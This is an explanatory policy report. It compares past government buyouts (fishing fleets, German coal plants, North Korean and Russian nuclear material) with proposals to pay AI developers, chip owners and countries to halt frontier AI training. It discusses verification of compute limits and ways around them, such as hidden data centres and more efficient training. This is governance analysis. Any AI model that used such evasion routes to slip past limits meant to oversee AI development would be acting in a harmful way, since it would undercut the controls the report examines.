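Governments have bought out other kinds of harmful or excess production, with mixed results. In New England, officials paid 79 fishing boats to leave an overfished area, but 62 idle boats soon began fishing there. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in 1994 in return for oil and the promise of two reactors, but it restarted them within nine years. Germany used auctions to close more than 10 gigawatts of coal power, but had to bring some plants back temporarily. The most durable deal was between the United States and Russia, and it had turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel by 2013.

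### Why other producers expand

When a producer closes, its customers look for another supplier and the price rises. Some customers then buy less, but other producers also make more, which undoes part of the closure. The part they undo depends on how strongly each side responds to the price:

share replaced = extra supply per $1 ÷ (extra supply per $1 + lost demand per $1)

In an invented example, a government closes plants that made 100 tonnes a year. For each dollar the price rises, other producers make 30 tonnes more and customers buy 20 tonnes less. The price therefore rises by $2, and the other producers replace 60 of the 100 tonnes. If a law stops them from expanding, the price rises by $5 and consumption falls by the full 100 tonnes, but the higher price increases the incentive to evade the law.

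Harstad (2012) argues in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* that a government can avoid much of this problem by choosing carefully what to buy. In the model, a group of countries wants to limit the damage from coal, and other countries don't care about it. Some deposits are much cheaper to mine than others. In an invented example, each tonne does $20 of damage and coal will sell for $60 once the group has cut its own output. The group should buy every foreign deposit that would cost between $40 and $60 a tonne to mine, and leave the coal in the ground.

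A deposit that costs $58 a tonne to mine would earn its owner only $2 a tonne, so the owner should sell the rights cheaply, and the group avoids $20 of damage a tonne. Mines with costs below $40 stay open, because their owners would lose more by closing than the $20 of damage avoided. The purchases also remove the deposits that other countries would have opened as the price rose, so the group can cut its own mining without causing more elsewhere.

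If coal sold for $50 before the policy, nobody was mining the deposit that costs $58 to extract. The group still has to buy it, because the policy will make it profitable to mine. A buyer that paid only existing producers would not buy this deposit.

In the model, this produces the ideal outcome even if some countries never join the group, but the assumptions are demanding. Harstad assumes that the group acts as one, that everyone knows what each deposit contains and costs, that countries keep trading until no two could gain from another sale, and that sellers keep their word. He acknowledges that a real government might sell a deposit and then nationalise it, look for new deposits to sell, or find cheaper ways to mine the ones it kept. The buyer might also delay payment. Where nationalisation is a risk, he suggests leasing deposits, so that the owner is paid for as long as it leaves the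 coal in the ground.

Paying outsiders can also make staying outside more attractive. In a simplified version of the model with identical countries, only three join the group when nobody can buy deposits. If the group can buy them but has to compensate each outsider in full, only two join.

This theory depends largely on the fact that nobody can create a new coal deposit. People can build new factories and boats, so a government that buys existing ones needs some other way to limit their number.

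### Fishing boats

Governments buy out fishing boats when a fleet can catch more than the fish stocks can support. Three American programmes set very different rules for the boats that remained. GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers New England and the Bering Sea. The Pacific coast programme is the subject of a study by Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026), in *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*

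| | New England, 1995–98 | Bering Sea, 1998 | Pacific coast, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $24.4 million | $90.2 million | $46 million |
| Boats removed | 79 | 9 | 91 |
| Their share of the fishery | 19% of the catch | 10% of the catch | 40% of trawler revenue |
| Part that remaining fishermen had to repay | none | $75 million | $36 million |
| Limit on expansion | no new permits, but hundreds of unused ones | no additional factory trawlers | future catch shares based on catches up to 2003 |

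In New England, the government bought fewer than 5 percent of the permits. In 1999, the holders of 796 permits still caught little or nothing, and any of them could start fishing more. The 62 boats that did had more than two-thirds of the fishing power of the boats the government had bought, judging by their length, tonnage and engines.

The actual catch recovered much less. In 1998 the newly active boats landed about a tenth of what the 79 boats had caught. Nine of the former owners GAO surveyed had used their payment to buy another boat and return, and their extra catch brought the total to about 15 percent. Most of the reduction had lasted, but the last purchases were only in May 1998, and the newly active boats could have caught much more. Another nine former owners now fished mainly for lobster, which was already overfished in those waters.

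The Bering Sea programme removed nine of the 30 factory trawlers, large ships that catch pollock and process it on board. The owners scrapped eight, and the law barred the ninth from American fisheries. The law also prohibited new factory trawlers except as replacements for existing ones. The remaining companies then formed a cooperative that guaranteed each a share of the catch. A company with a guaranteed share has no reason to buy a faster ship to beat its rivals to the fish, and the cooperative soon withdrew four more ships without being paid to.

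Each Bering Sea boat cost about $10 million to buy out, compared with $309,000 in New England. But per tonne of yearly catch, the Bering Sea programme cost about $800 and the New England programme $3,600. The price per boat is therefore a poor guide to value. The lower cost per tonne does not prove that the Bering Sea programme was better value either, because pollock is a cheap fish caught in huge quantities.

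On the Pacific coast, the government announced at the time of the buyout that catching more after 2003 would not earn an owner a larger catch share later, which removed one reason to invest in a bigger boat. Strabo and colleagues compared boats in ports that lost many competitors with boats in ports that lost few. For each percentage point of capacity that left a port, the remaining boats' revenue rose by 1.4 percent. Over seven years, the fishermen who stayed gained about $4.66, after costs, for each dollar they paid in fees towards the buyout.

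This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because changes that affected the whole coast should cancel out. But it measures fishermen's income and provides little information about the fish.

Capacity can also remain unused for reasons unrelated to the rules. Washington State bought salmon permits in the 1990s but did not bar holders of unused permits from the fishery. Few fishermen returned, because the salmon catch had fallen by 40 percent and demand was weak. GAO expected unused permits to be used again if conditions improved.

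Europe spent much more and achieved less. The European Union set aside €1.6 billion for scrapping boats between 1994 and 2013, according to World Fishing, a trade magazine. The European Court of Auditors judged the efforts to reduce overcapacity unsuccessful in *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011). Some of the scrapped boats had barely affected the stocks that the programmes were meant to protect, and the same European fund was paying for improvements that could help other boats catch more fish.

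Which boats were bought depended partly on who wanted to sell. Groves and Squires (2007), in *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, observe that the boats offered are often old, in need of repair and bad at catching fish, and that many of their owners are close to retirement. The government then pays for departures that would soon have happened anyway. The European fleet shrank, but a 2026 European Commission study found that it was still out of balance with the fish available.

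### German coal plants

A 2020 German law required all coal plants to close by 2038 and set up auctions in which owners of hard (black) coal plants could compete for compensation if they closed early. From 2027, the government could order these plants to close without compensation. A few companies owned most of the plants burning lignite, or brown coal, so the government negotiated with them instead. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) calls Germany the only country to have tried such auctions.

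Owners submitted secret bids in euros per megawatt of capacity. As in China's halon auction, the lowest bids won, though the German government first adjusted the ranking for carbon emissions. It lowered the maximum price over time to encourage early bids. If too few owners took part in a round, the oldest plant could be forced to close without compensation.

Germany's first round of bidding for early coal plant closures attracted plenty of bidders. According to Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*, the winners asked for an average of €66,259 per megawatt, well below the maximum of €165,000, and the total came to €317 million. By the third round, there were fewer bids than the government wanted, and even the most expensive one won. The average rose to about €103,000, Clean Energy Wire reported. Interest fell further in the last round, in 2023,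 when owners offered only 280 of the 542 megawatts sought, but the maximum had also fallen by then, and no winner received more than €85,000.

A short deadline may also have kept prices low in the first round. Winners had to stop selling coal power within a month, which suited owners who already planned to close. As in China, some of the money may therefore have gone to plants that would have closed without it. Two-thirds of the capacity chosen in that round belonged to modern plants. They ranked higher because they ran more often and so emitted more in total, although older plants emitted more per unit of electricity.

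Closing a coal plant also frees some of the emission permits that European companies trade under a cap on total emissions. Permits become cheaper and other companies can emit more, much as other producers expand after a buyout. The German government said it would cancel a matching number of permits. Without the cancellation, the closures would have done little to lower total emissions.

It was relatively easy to check that owners had shut their coal plants as agreed. A coal plant is large, burns trainloads of fuel and feeds a metered grid, so an owner could hardly run one in secret.

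Security of supply was a bigger difficulty. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, gas became scarce and the government let closed coal plants return to the market. By January 2023, 12 plants with a total capacity of 4,166 megawatts had done so, about 40 percent of the capacity the auctions had bought by then. The emergency measure ended in 2024. The plants could return because their owners had not yet dismantled them, which in this case was fortunate for German electricity users.

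The auctions covered over 40 facilities in all, according to *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that ran them. The last winners had until March 2026 to stop burning coal. The regulator will now order the remaining plants to close, starting with the oldest, without paying their owners. German law also prohibits new coal plants, so none can be built to replace those that close.

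### North Korea's plutonium

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States tried to buy out North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. According to KEDO, the international consortium set up to carry out the deal, North Korea agreed to freeze a working 5-megawatt reactor, two reactors under construction, of 50 and 200 megawatts, and an unfinished plant for separating plutonium from used fuel.

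In return, North Korea would get two modern reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts by 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was ready. The new reactors were of a type less useful for making bombs. The United States also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group.

Under the agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, the oil was to "offset the energy foregone due to the freeze". In an ordinary oil-fired power station, 500,000 tons a year would generate roughly 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours. That is close to what all three reactors could have produced in a year if North Korea had finished the other two, and more than 40 times what the working one could. The United States was therefore mostly paying for production that had not started. This was reasonable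 if the aim was to prevent the larger reactors from making plutonium, but it also rewarded North Korea for starting to build them.

International inspectors could check that the listed sites stayed idle. But under the agreement, North Korea could wait at least five years before it had to dismantle its plants, let inspectors into suspected waste sites or give up its used reactor fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). It kept everything it needed to start again, including the plutonium in that fuel.

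The freeze also left North Korea another way to build a bomb, using highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Enrichment equipment can sit in an ordinary-looking building far from any reactor. Joel Wit, who had coordinated the agreement at the US State Department, later said that American officials had known about North Korean cheating on uranium since 1998. Inspectors at the frozen sites could not have detected the cheating, just as auditors at declared CFC plants could not find undeclared ones.

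The United States confronted North Korea over the uranium in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then restarted its reactor. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

The United States had known about North Korea's cheating for four years and carried on with the deal, so the cheating does not fully explain the collapse. The new reactors were also years behind schedule, so North Korea could say it had not received the main thing it was promised. Each side's biggest gain was due at the end of the agreement, and by 2002 neither had much reason to believe the agreement would be completed.

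Still, the freeze kept the reactor idle for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger ones. That may have been worth the oil, even though the agreement failed to end the weapons programme.

### Russia's weapons uranium

A year earlier, in February 1993, the United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russia over 20 years. Russia was dismantling thousands of warheads after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it had a great deal of this uranium that someone might steal or put back into weapons. The 500 tonnes was enough for about 20,000 warheads, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013). The two governments expected the purchase to cost roughly $12 billion, or $600,000 a warhead.

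Russia first diluted the uranium. Bomb material is about 90 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, while most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 percent. Workers turned the metal into a gas and mixed it with uranium that contained much less uranium-235. By 2000 Russia was diluting 30 tonnes a year, which made about 900 tonnes of reactor fuel, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Reversing the dilution would have required enriching the uranium again, and Russia shipped the fuel to the United States, where power companies bought it and used it up.

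Where the mixing took place, American monitors measured the flow of weapons uranium, weaker uranium and the mixture, each in its own pipe. The amounts going in had to match the amount coming out, as in an audit of a CFC plant's raw materials. Russia also had the right to monitor American plants, and Thomas (2013) notes in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* that these checks would continue until all the fuel had left the plants.

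The last shipment arrived in December 2013. The programme at times supplied the fuel for about a tenth of American electricity, and over its life it met about a third of the country's uranium enrichment needs (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013*, 2013). Much of the money therefore came from power companies that needed fuel anyway. Few buyers of CFC plants or old fishing boats could expect to recover their costs this way.

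The deal did not close a producer, however. Russia had already stopped making uranium for weapons in the late 1980s, and it kept hundreds of tonnes outside the sale. Its enrichment plants stayed open and kept selling ordinary reactor fuel to the same American company, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*. The purchase permanently removed a dangerous stock, which is easier than ensuring a country never produces more.

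### What separated the lasting deals from the others?

| Purchase | Could the seller resume? | Could something else take its place? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England boats | yes, with another boat | yes, boats with unused permits | partly |
| Bering Sea trawlers | no | hardly, because the law closed entry | yes, when GAO reported in 2000 |
| German coal plants | yes, until dismantled | other plants could run more, but nobody could build new ones | mostly |
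| North Korean plutonium | yes, the plants were intact | yes, secret uranium enrichment | no |
| Russian uranium | not with the uranium it sold | yes, from its remaining stock or new enrichment | yes, for the 500 tonnes |

The purchases that lasted were hard for the seller to reverse. Russia's uranium was in American reactors, and most of the Bering Sea trawlers had been scrapped. North Korea had only switched its plants off and could restart them. Germany's experience suggests that permanent closure carries a risk, since a country may later need what it has closed, but no country has a comparable need for an emergency supply of plutonium.

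Closing entry seems to have mattered just as much in the markets with many producers. The New England and Bering Sea programmes took place in the same country in the same decade, but New England's left hundreds of unused permits valid and began to lose its gains almost at once. The law had to stop others from replacing the capacity the government had just bought, but it did not have to ban all fishing or coal power.

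The order of the exchange is a more likely explanation than monitoring for why the two nuclear deals turned out differently, because inspectors had good access to the agreed sites in both. Russia handed over some uranium and received some money every year, so either side could have quit without losing much, and both kept finding it worthwhile to continue. North Korea and the United States each had to wait years for what they most wanted.

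These four kinds of purchase cannot prove a general rule, because they were chosen for their differences and many things varied at once. Russia wanted good relations with the United States in the 1990s, and the Bering Sea had a few large companies to deal with, while New England had more than a thousand permit holders. Either fact might explain the outcome just as well as the terms of the deal do. Choosing different cases could also have made buyouts look better or worse.

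## Could AI developers be paid to stop or slow down?

Governments could pay AI developers to stop, but buying out the market leaders would be enormously expensive and would gain little time. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of them, were together worth about $3 trillion in November 2026, and the best model that anyone could download was only about three months behind the best commercial ones. The case is better for smaller payments to owners of AI chips, researchers, and countries that would otherwise stay out of an agreement.

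### What a buyer could buy

Officials could measure a CFC plant's output by weight. An AI developer produces models, programs that learn from huge amounts of data in a process called training. The most advanced, called frontier models, need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A buyer could pay a developer to accept a limit at any of several points in this process.

| What the developer sells | What it could still do | Main way around the limit |
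|---|---|---|
| An end to training above a threshold | sell its existing models | better methods that need less computation |
| Closure or supervised use of data centres | approved work under supervision | small, undeclared data centres |
| Its chips | research that needs few chips | buying or renting other chips |
| A delay in releasing new models | train them and use them itself | none needed, since progress continues in private |

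*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that combines the first two limits. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly below what some developers near the frontier were using in mid-2025. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to sit in a monitored data centre. The owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models.

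A cruder option is to cap the electricity used by new data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts each may add. Electricity is easy to measure, but newer chips do more work with the same power, so a fixed cap would allow more computing over time.

Supervising data centres also requires decisions that CFC auditors never had to make. Plan A, a proposal that its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo discusses in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would have the United States and China slow AI research and make it public, so that AI far beyond human ability arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. The critique *AI 2040* objects that the plan has almost no procedure for deciding which uses of the chips to allow. While a CFC auditor could compare a plant's output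 with its ceiling, an AI inspector would have to judge whether a particular experiment was dangerous, and the American and Chinese inspectors might disagree.

Delayed release is easy to check but probably the worst thing to pay for. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that a model it had not released could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A company can use such a model in its own research for months before selling it. It may also have its own reasons to hold a model back, so the buyer could be paying for a delay that would have happened anyway.

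### Who would pay, and who would ban?

Published proposals for payment mostly direct the money to someone other than the leading developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives or other support for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, where inspectors could watch them more easily. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take control of chips under its power to seize private property for public use, but the Constitution would require it to pay the owners. They also cite a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work as a precedent for paying AI researchers who lose their jobs.

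Other proposals would offer countries technology or money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans to share AI technology with states that join a treaty, which might attract states with no leading AI companies. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes making developers buy permits for the computing power they use. Part of the proceeds could pay for AI infrastructure and auditing in emerging economies.

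The argument for compensation is mostly practical. A company that receives a fair price has less reason to fight a limit in court, lobby against it or move abroad. A country that gets something in return has a reason to let inspectors in.

Supporters of a ban reply that a deal with one company leaves the others free to continue. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if OpenAI shut down, another company or country would take its place. It also expresses doubt that the top companies' executives are honest enough to make deals with. The replacement objection is much harder to answer than the doubt about honesty, which is a reason for inspections whether or not the companies are paid.

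A rule can cost a government less than a payment. Suppose two labs each expect to be worth $100 billion if both race and $120 billion if both slow down, because slowing is safer. If only one slows down, it is worth $40 billion and its rival $180 billion. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. To make slowing down the better choice in every case, the government would have to pay each lab more than $60 billion. If a law required both to slow down, the government would pay only for enforcement, and each lab would be worth $20 billion more than if both raced. Axios describes the real labs as facing this kind of dilemma, and in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

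Under a liability scheme, developers would pay for harm instead of being paid to stop. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* proposes that they pay part of the public cost of harms such as cyberattacks that their models make possible. This gives a company a reason to be careful, while a buyout can make a dangerous project more valuable. But the scheme only works if someone can trace the attack to AI, which the article acknowledges is a big assumption, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

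*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) surveys further options, including licences for large training runs, a halt to chip production, and a system in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Licensing would let safe work continue, but regulators would have to know in advance which work is safe. Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

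Governments could also withhold the most advanced chips from countries that stay outside an agreement, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. This costs the public far less than a buyout, but it gives those countries a stronger reason to make their own chips.

### How AI compares with CFCs

Frontier AI has few producers, which is fairly encouraging. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so two governments could control most of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

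*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI labs, finds that each extra lab adds to the total risk, even though each lab may then put a smaller share of its computing power into research. This suggests that buying out one lab would lower the total risk, but the remaining labs might do more research. In the model, restraint by one lab also achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

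The 2010 deadline limited the profits that CFC producers could claim to be losing. AI developers have no legal deadline to stop, so a company can claim lost profits for as long as it expects to exist.

AI companies have better substitutes to sell than most CFC producers had. They could stop training larger models and keep selling their existing ones, along with specialised tools for medicine or driving, and lose only the income from future improvements. But an old model sells badly next to a rival's newer one, so this would protect a company's income only if its competitors stopped too.

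Dismantling would be much harder. Inspectors can destroy chips, and the draft treaty would count even broken chips as working until someone had certified their destruction. But a trained model is a file that its owner can copy almost for free, which a CFC producer could not do with its chemicals. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's threshold and had released many of them to the public. The treaty could restrict large-scale retraining of those models, but it could not stop people using them.

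A data centre also resembles a swing plant, because the chips used to run existing models for customers can also train a new one. Switching a chemical plant from one product to another at least left evidence in its raw materials. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips could eventually show how they were being used, but Scher and colleagues think ideal versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to the data centres.

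The timing of a buyout matters even more for AI than it did for CFCs. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips able to run it. Paying developers to stop after such a model had leaked would not prevent others from running it, just as closing a CFC plant would not have ended supply if every customer could make the chemical themselves.

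AI chips are a good counterpart to carbon tetrachloride, the raw material that helped auditors check CFC production. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only two would cap it.

Inspectors have some room for error at first, because training takes so much computation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. But as training methods improve, the computation needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, an ability that now takes 10^24 operations would take one twenty-seventh as many, and 16 H100s could reach it in 27 days. The draft treaty therefore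 restricts research as well as chips, whereas no CFC agreement had to restrict research into more efficient processes.

Hidden projects would probably be smaller than today's leading ones. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the top labs had before the deal. That would make the project much slower, if the estimate is right and training methods do not improve quickly.

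### What would it cost?

The Fund calculated payments to producers by starting with the profit they would lose, and OpenAI would receive nothing for lost profit. The company reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so on those figures closing the whole company would save its owners money.

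OpenAI might also improve its finances by ending only its frontier research. Its revenue and loss imply costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that racing labs use half of their computing power for research. If half of OpenAI's costs also went to research, ending it would save almost $10.5 billion and leave the company close to breaking even. This estimate is rough because OpenAI has costs other than computing, and customers might leave if its models stopped improving.

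Investors value AI developers for what they may earn later. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

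The two companies together were therefore worth about $3 trillion. That is around 9,000 times the $327 million that the Multilateral Fund had approved by November 2008 for closing production, excluding halons and certain industrial processes. The $3 trillion leaves out Google, whose AI work is part of a much larger business. At a 10 percent discount rate, $3 trillion is the value today of $300 billion in profit every year forever.

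A legal end date could greatly reduce the price, because so much of the expected profit is far in the future. Suppose a developer will lose $40 billion a year for three years and then earn $200 billion a year, and that all of this depends on continuing to train frontier models. The table shows what it would lose by stopping now, at the same 10 percent discount rate.

| When the law would end its training anyway | Value today of the profit it gives up |
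|---|---|
| Never | $1,403 billion |
| After 10 years | $632 billion |
| After 5 years | $161 billion |
| After 3 years | nothing |

If the law set a three-year deadline, the developer would be better off stopping at once, because it would never reach the profitable years. This would work only if investors believed the deadline, and they would probably fight it. A government strong enough to pass such a law might also decide it did not need to pay.

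The companies' contracts would add to the cost. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion. Someone who bought the company's shares would still have to pay the suppliers for computing power that nobody could use for frontier training, find other customers for it, or negotiate a way out. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that so much investment now depends on rapid progress that investors will not let the companies slow down.

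Paying for particular assets would be much cheaper. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a government could buy 100,000 of them for $3.1 billion. Paying each of the 5,000 researchers at the top companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year. Neither payment would compensate the shareholders, and their companies could still hire other people and buy other chips unless the law prohibited it.

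Even $3 trillion could be worth paying if it made people much safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the $10 million at which American officials value a life to argue that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Three trillion dollars is about $8,800 for each American, so by Jones's reasoning it would be well spent if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.09 percentage points. This calculation gives the most a buyer should pay for that reduction, but it doesn't show whether closing two companies would achieve it.

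### Who would take the leaders' place?

How much time a buyout gains depends on how far behind the next developers are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, would not be part of a deal with the leading American developers.

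If all the leading developers stopped and Moonshot kept its present pace, Moonshot would match today's best public models in about three months. From then on, the frontier would be about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at their market value would cost $1 trillion for each month of delay, even if Google agreed to stop without payment.

Adding Moonshot to the deal would not help for long. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American model of this kind, about six months behind the leaders. Even if governments bought out every developer ahead of Amazon, they would gain only about three more months.

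The real delay could be longer, because the comparison covers only released models and the leaders may have better ones in private, as Anthropic did in April. Followers also learn from the leaders' products and published research, and might slow down without them. But followers would gain the leaders' customers, and probably some of their staff and unneeded chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

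A buyout could also finance new competitors. The shareholders would receive $3 trillion in cash, and many of them know AI well and believe in its future. Some would presumably invest in new AI companies, as some New England fishermen used their buyout money to buy another boat. A contract could forbid the sellers to return to the industry, but it could not stop other people from starting AI companies in the hope of selling them to the government.

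Paying researchers to stay away from frontier work would slow newcomers somewhat, because few people have the experience. This may work less well as AI does more of the research. By June 2026, according to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. A new company with a good model and enough chips may need fewer of the researchers the government had paid to leave.

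The law would therefore have to limit everyone's access to large numbers of chips, or the government would have to buy out each new leading developer in turn. Once the limit was in place, payments could partly compensate companies that had already built data centres.

AI labs might also race less without being paid to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that if every lab publishes all its research findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so labs slow to the pace they would choose together. Plan A includes a similar rule. The result depends on complete and immediate publication, which companies have good reason to avoid and which would also help newcomers outside the agreement.

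### Could rivals pay each other?

A rich developer might offer to pay its competitors to stop, which would spare taxpayers the cost. But this would also remove the developer's competition, and such agreements can raise antitrust concerns in the United States even when no one is paid.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as models became more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They are seeking a court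 order and damages of three times their losses.

The lawsuit relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and the consumers treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. A payment between rivals would make such a case easier to bring, because plaintiffs could point to a contract and a price.

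A company can avoid much of the competition-law risk by pausing on its own. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from a system in which several labs promise to pause whenever one lab's model fails a safety test. The shared promise may count as an agreement to restrict output. A pause required by law would not break competition law.

The companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, a bid the Trump administration calls "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The head of the Federal Trade Commission has also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

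Competition lawyers have been less dismissive of the problem, but most dislike the idea of an antitrust exemption. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, though many wanted regulators to explain what companies may do. One warned that a Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

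Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable. A slowdown would fail if newcomers could build frontier models, but keeping them out would let the present leaders hold the market and face less pressure to cut prices. CFC quotas carried a similar risk. An AI buyout would be easier to defend legally if governments set the limits and paid for them, and the public could then at least demand lower prices or a share of the profits.

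### Paying countries to join

Governments would find it easier to check large data centres than many of the things they have paid people to give up. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Chip production is also highly concentrated, and Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. A coalition that controlled the supply could reward countries that joined and refuse to sell to those that did not.

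For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions if that is not enough. The ozone treaty similarly combined money with trade restrictions. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, close to what the Fund had approved by 2008 for closing production. This would be a substantial offer to a country with few chips, but it is tiny compared with the value of one leading AI developer.

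Giving chips away would be risky, because the country could use them for the work it had promised not to do. It would be safer to keep them in monitored data centres and let the country use approved models over the internet. The coalition could cut off access if inspectors found a violation, much as the Fund could withhold an instalment. A country might build data centres to strengthen its claim to compensation, so the coalition would need an early cut-off date. The draft treaty would have governments register their large groups of chips within 120 days, and that deadline could serve as the cut-off.

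An offer on this scale would do little to persuade China or the United States. Both have leading developers, and each would mainly want proof that the other had stopped. Payment is more likely to matter for countries that could host a new developer after those two had agreed to stop.
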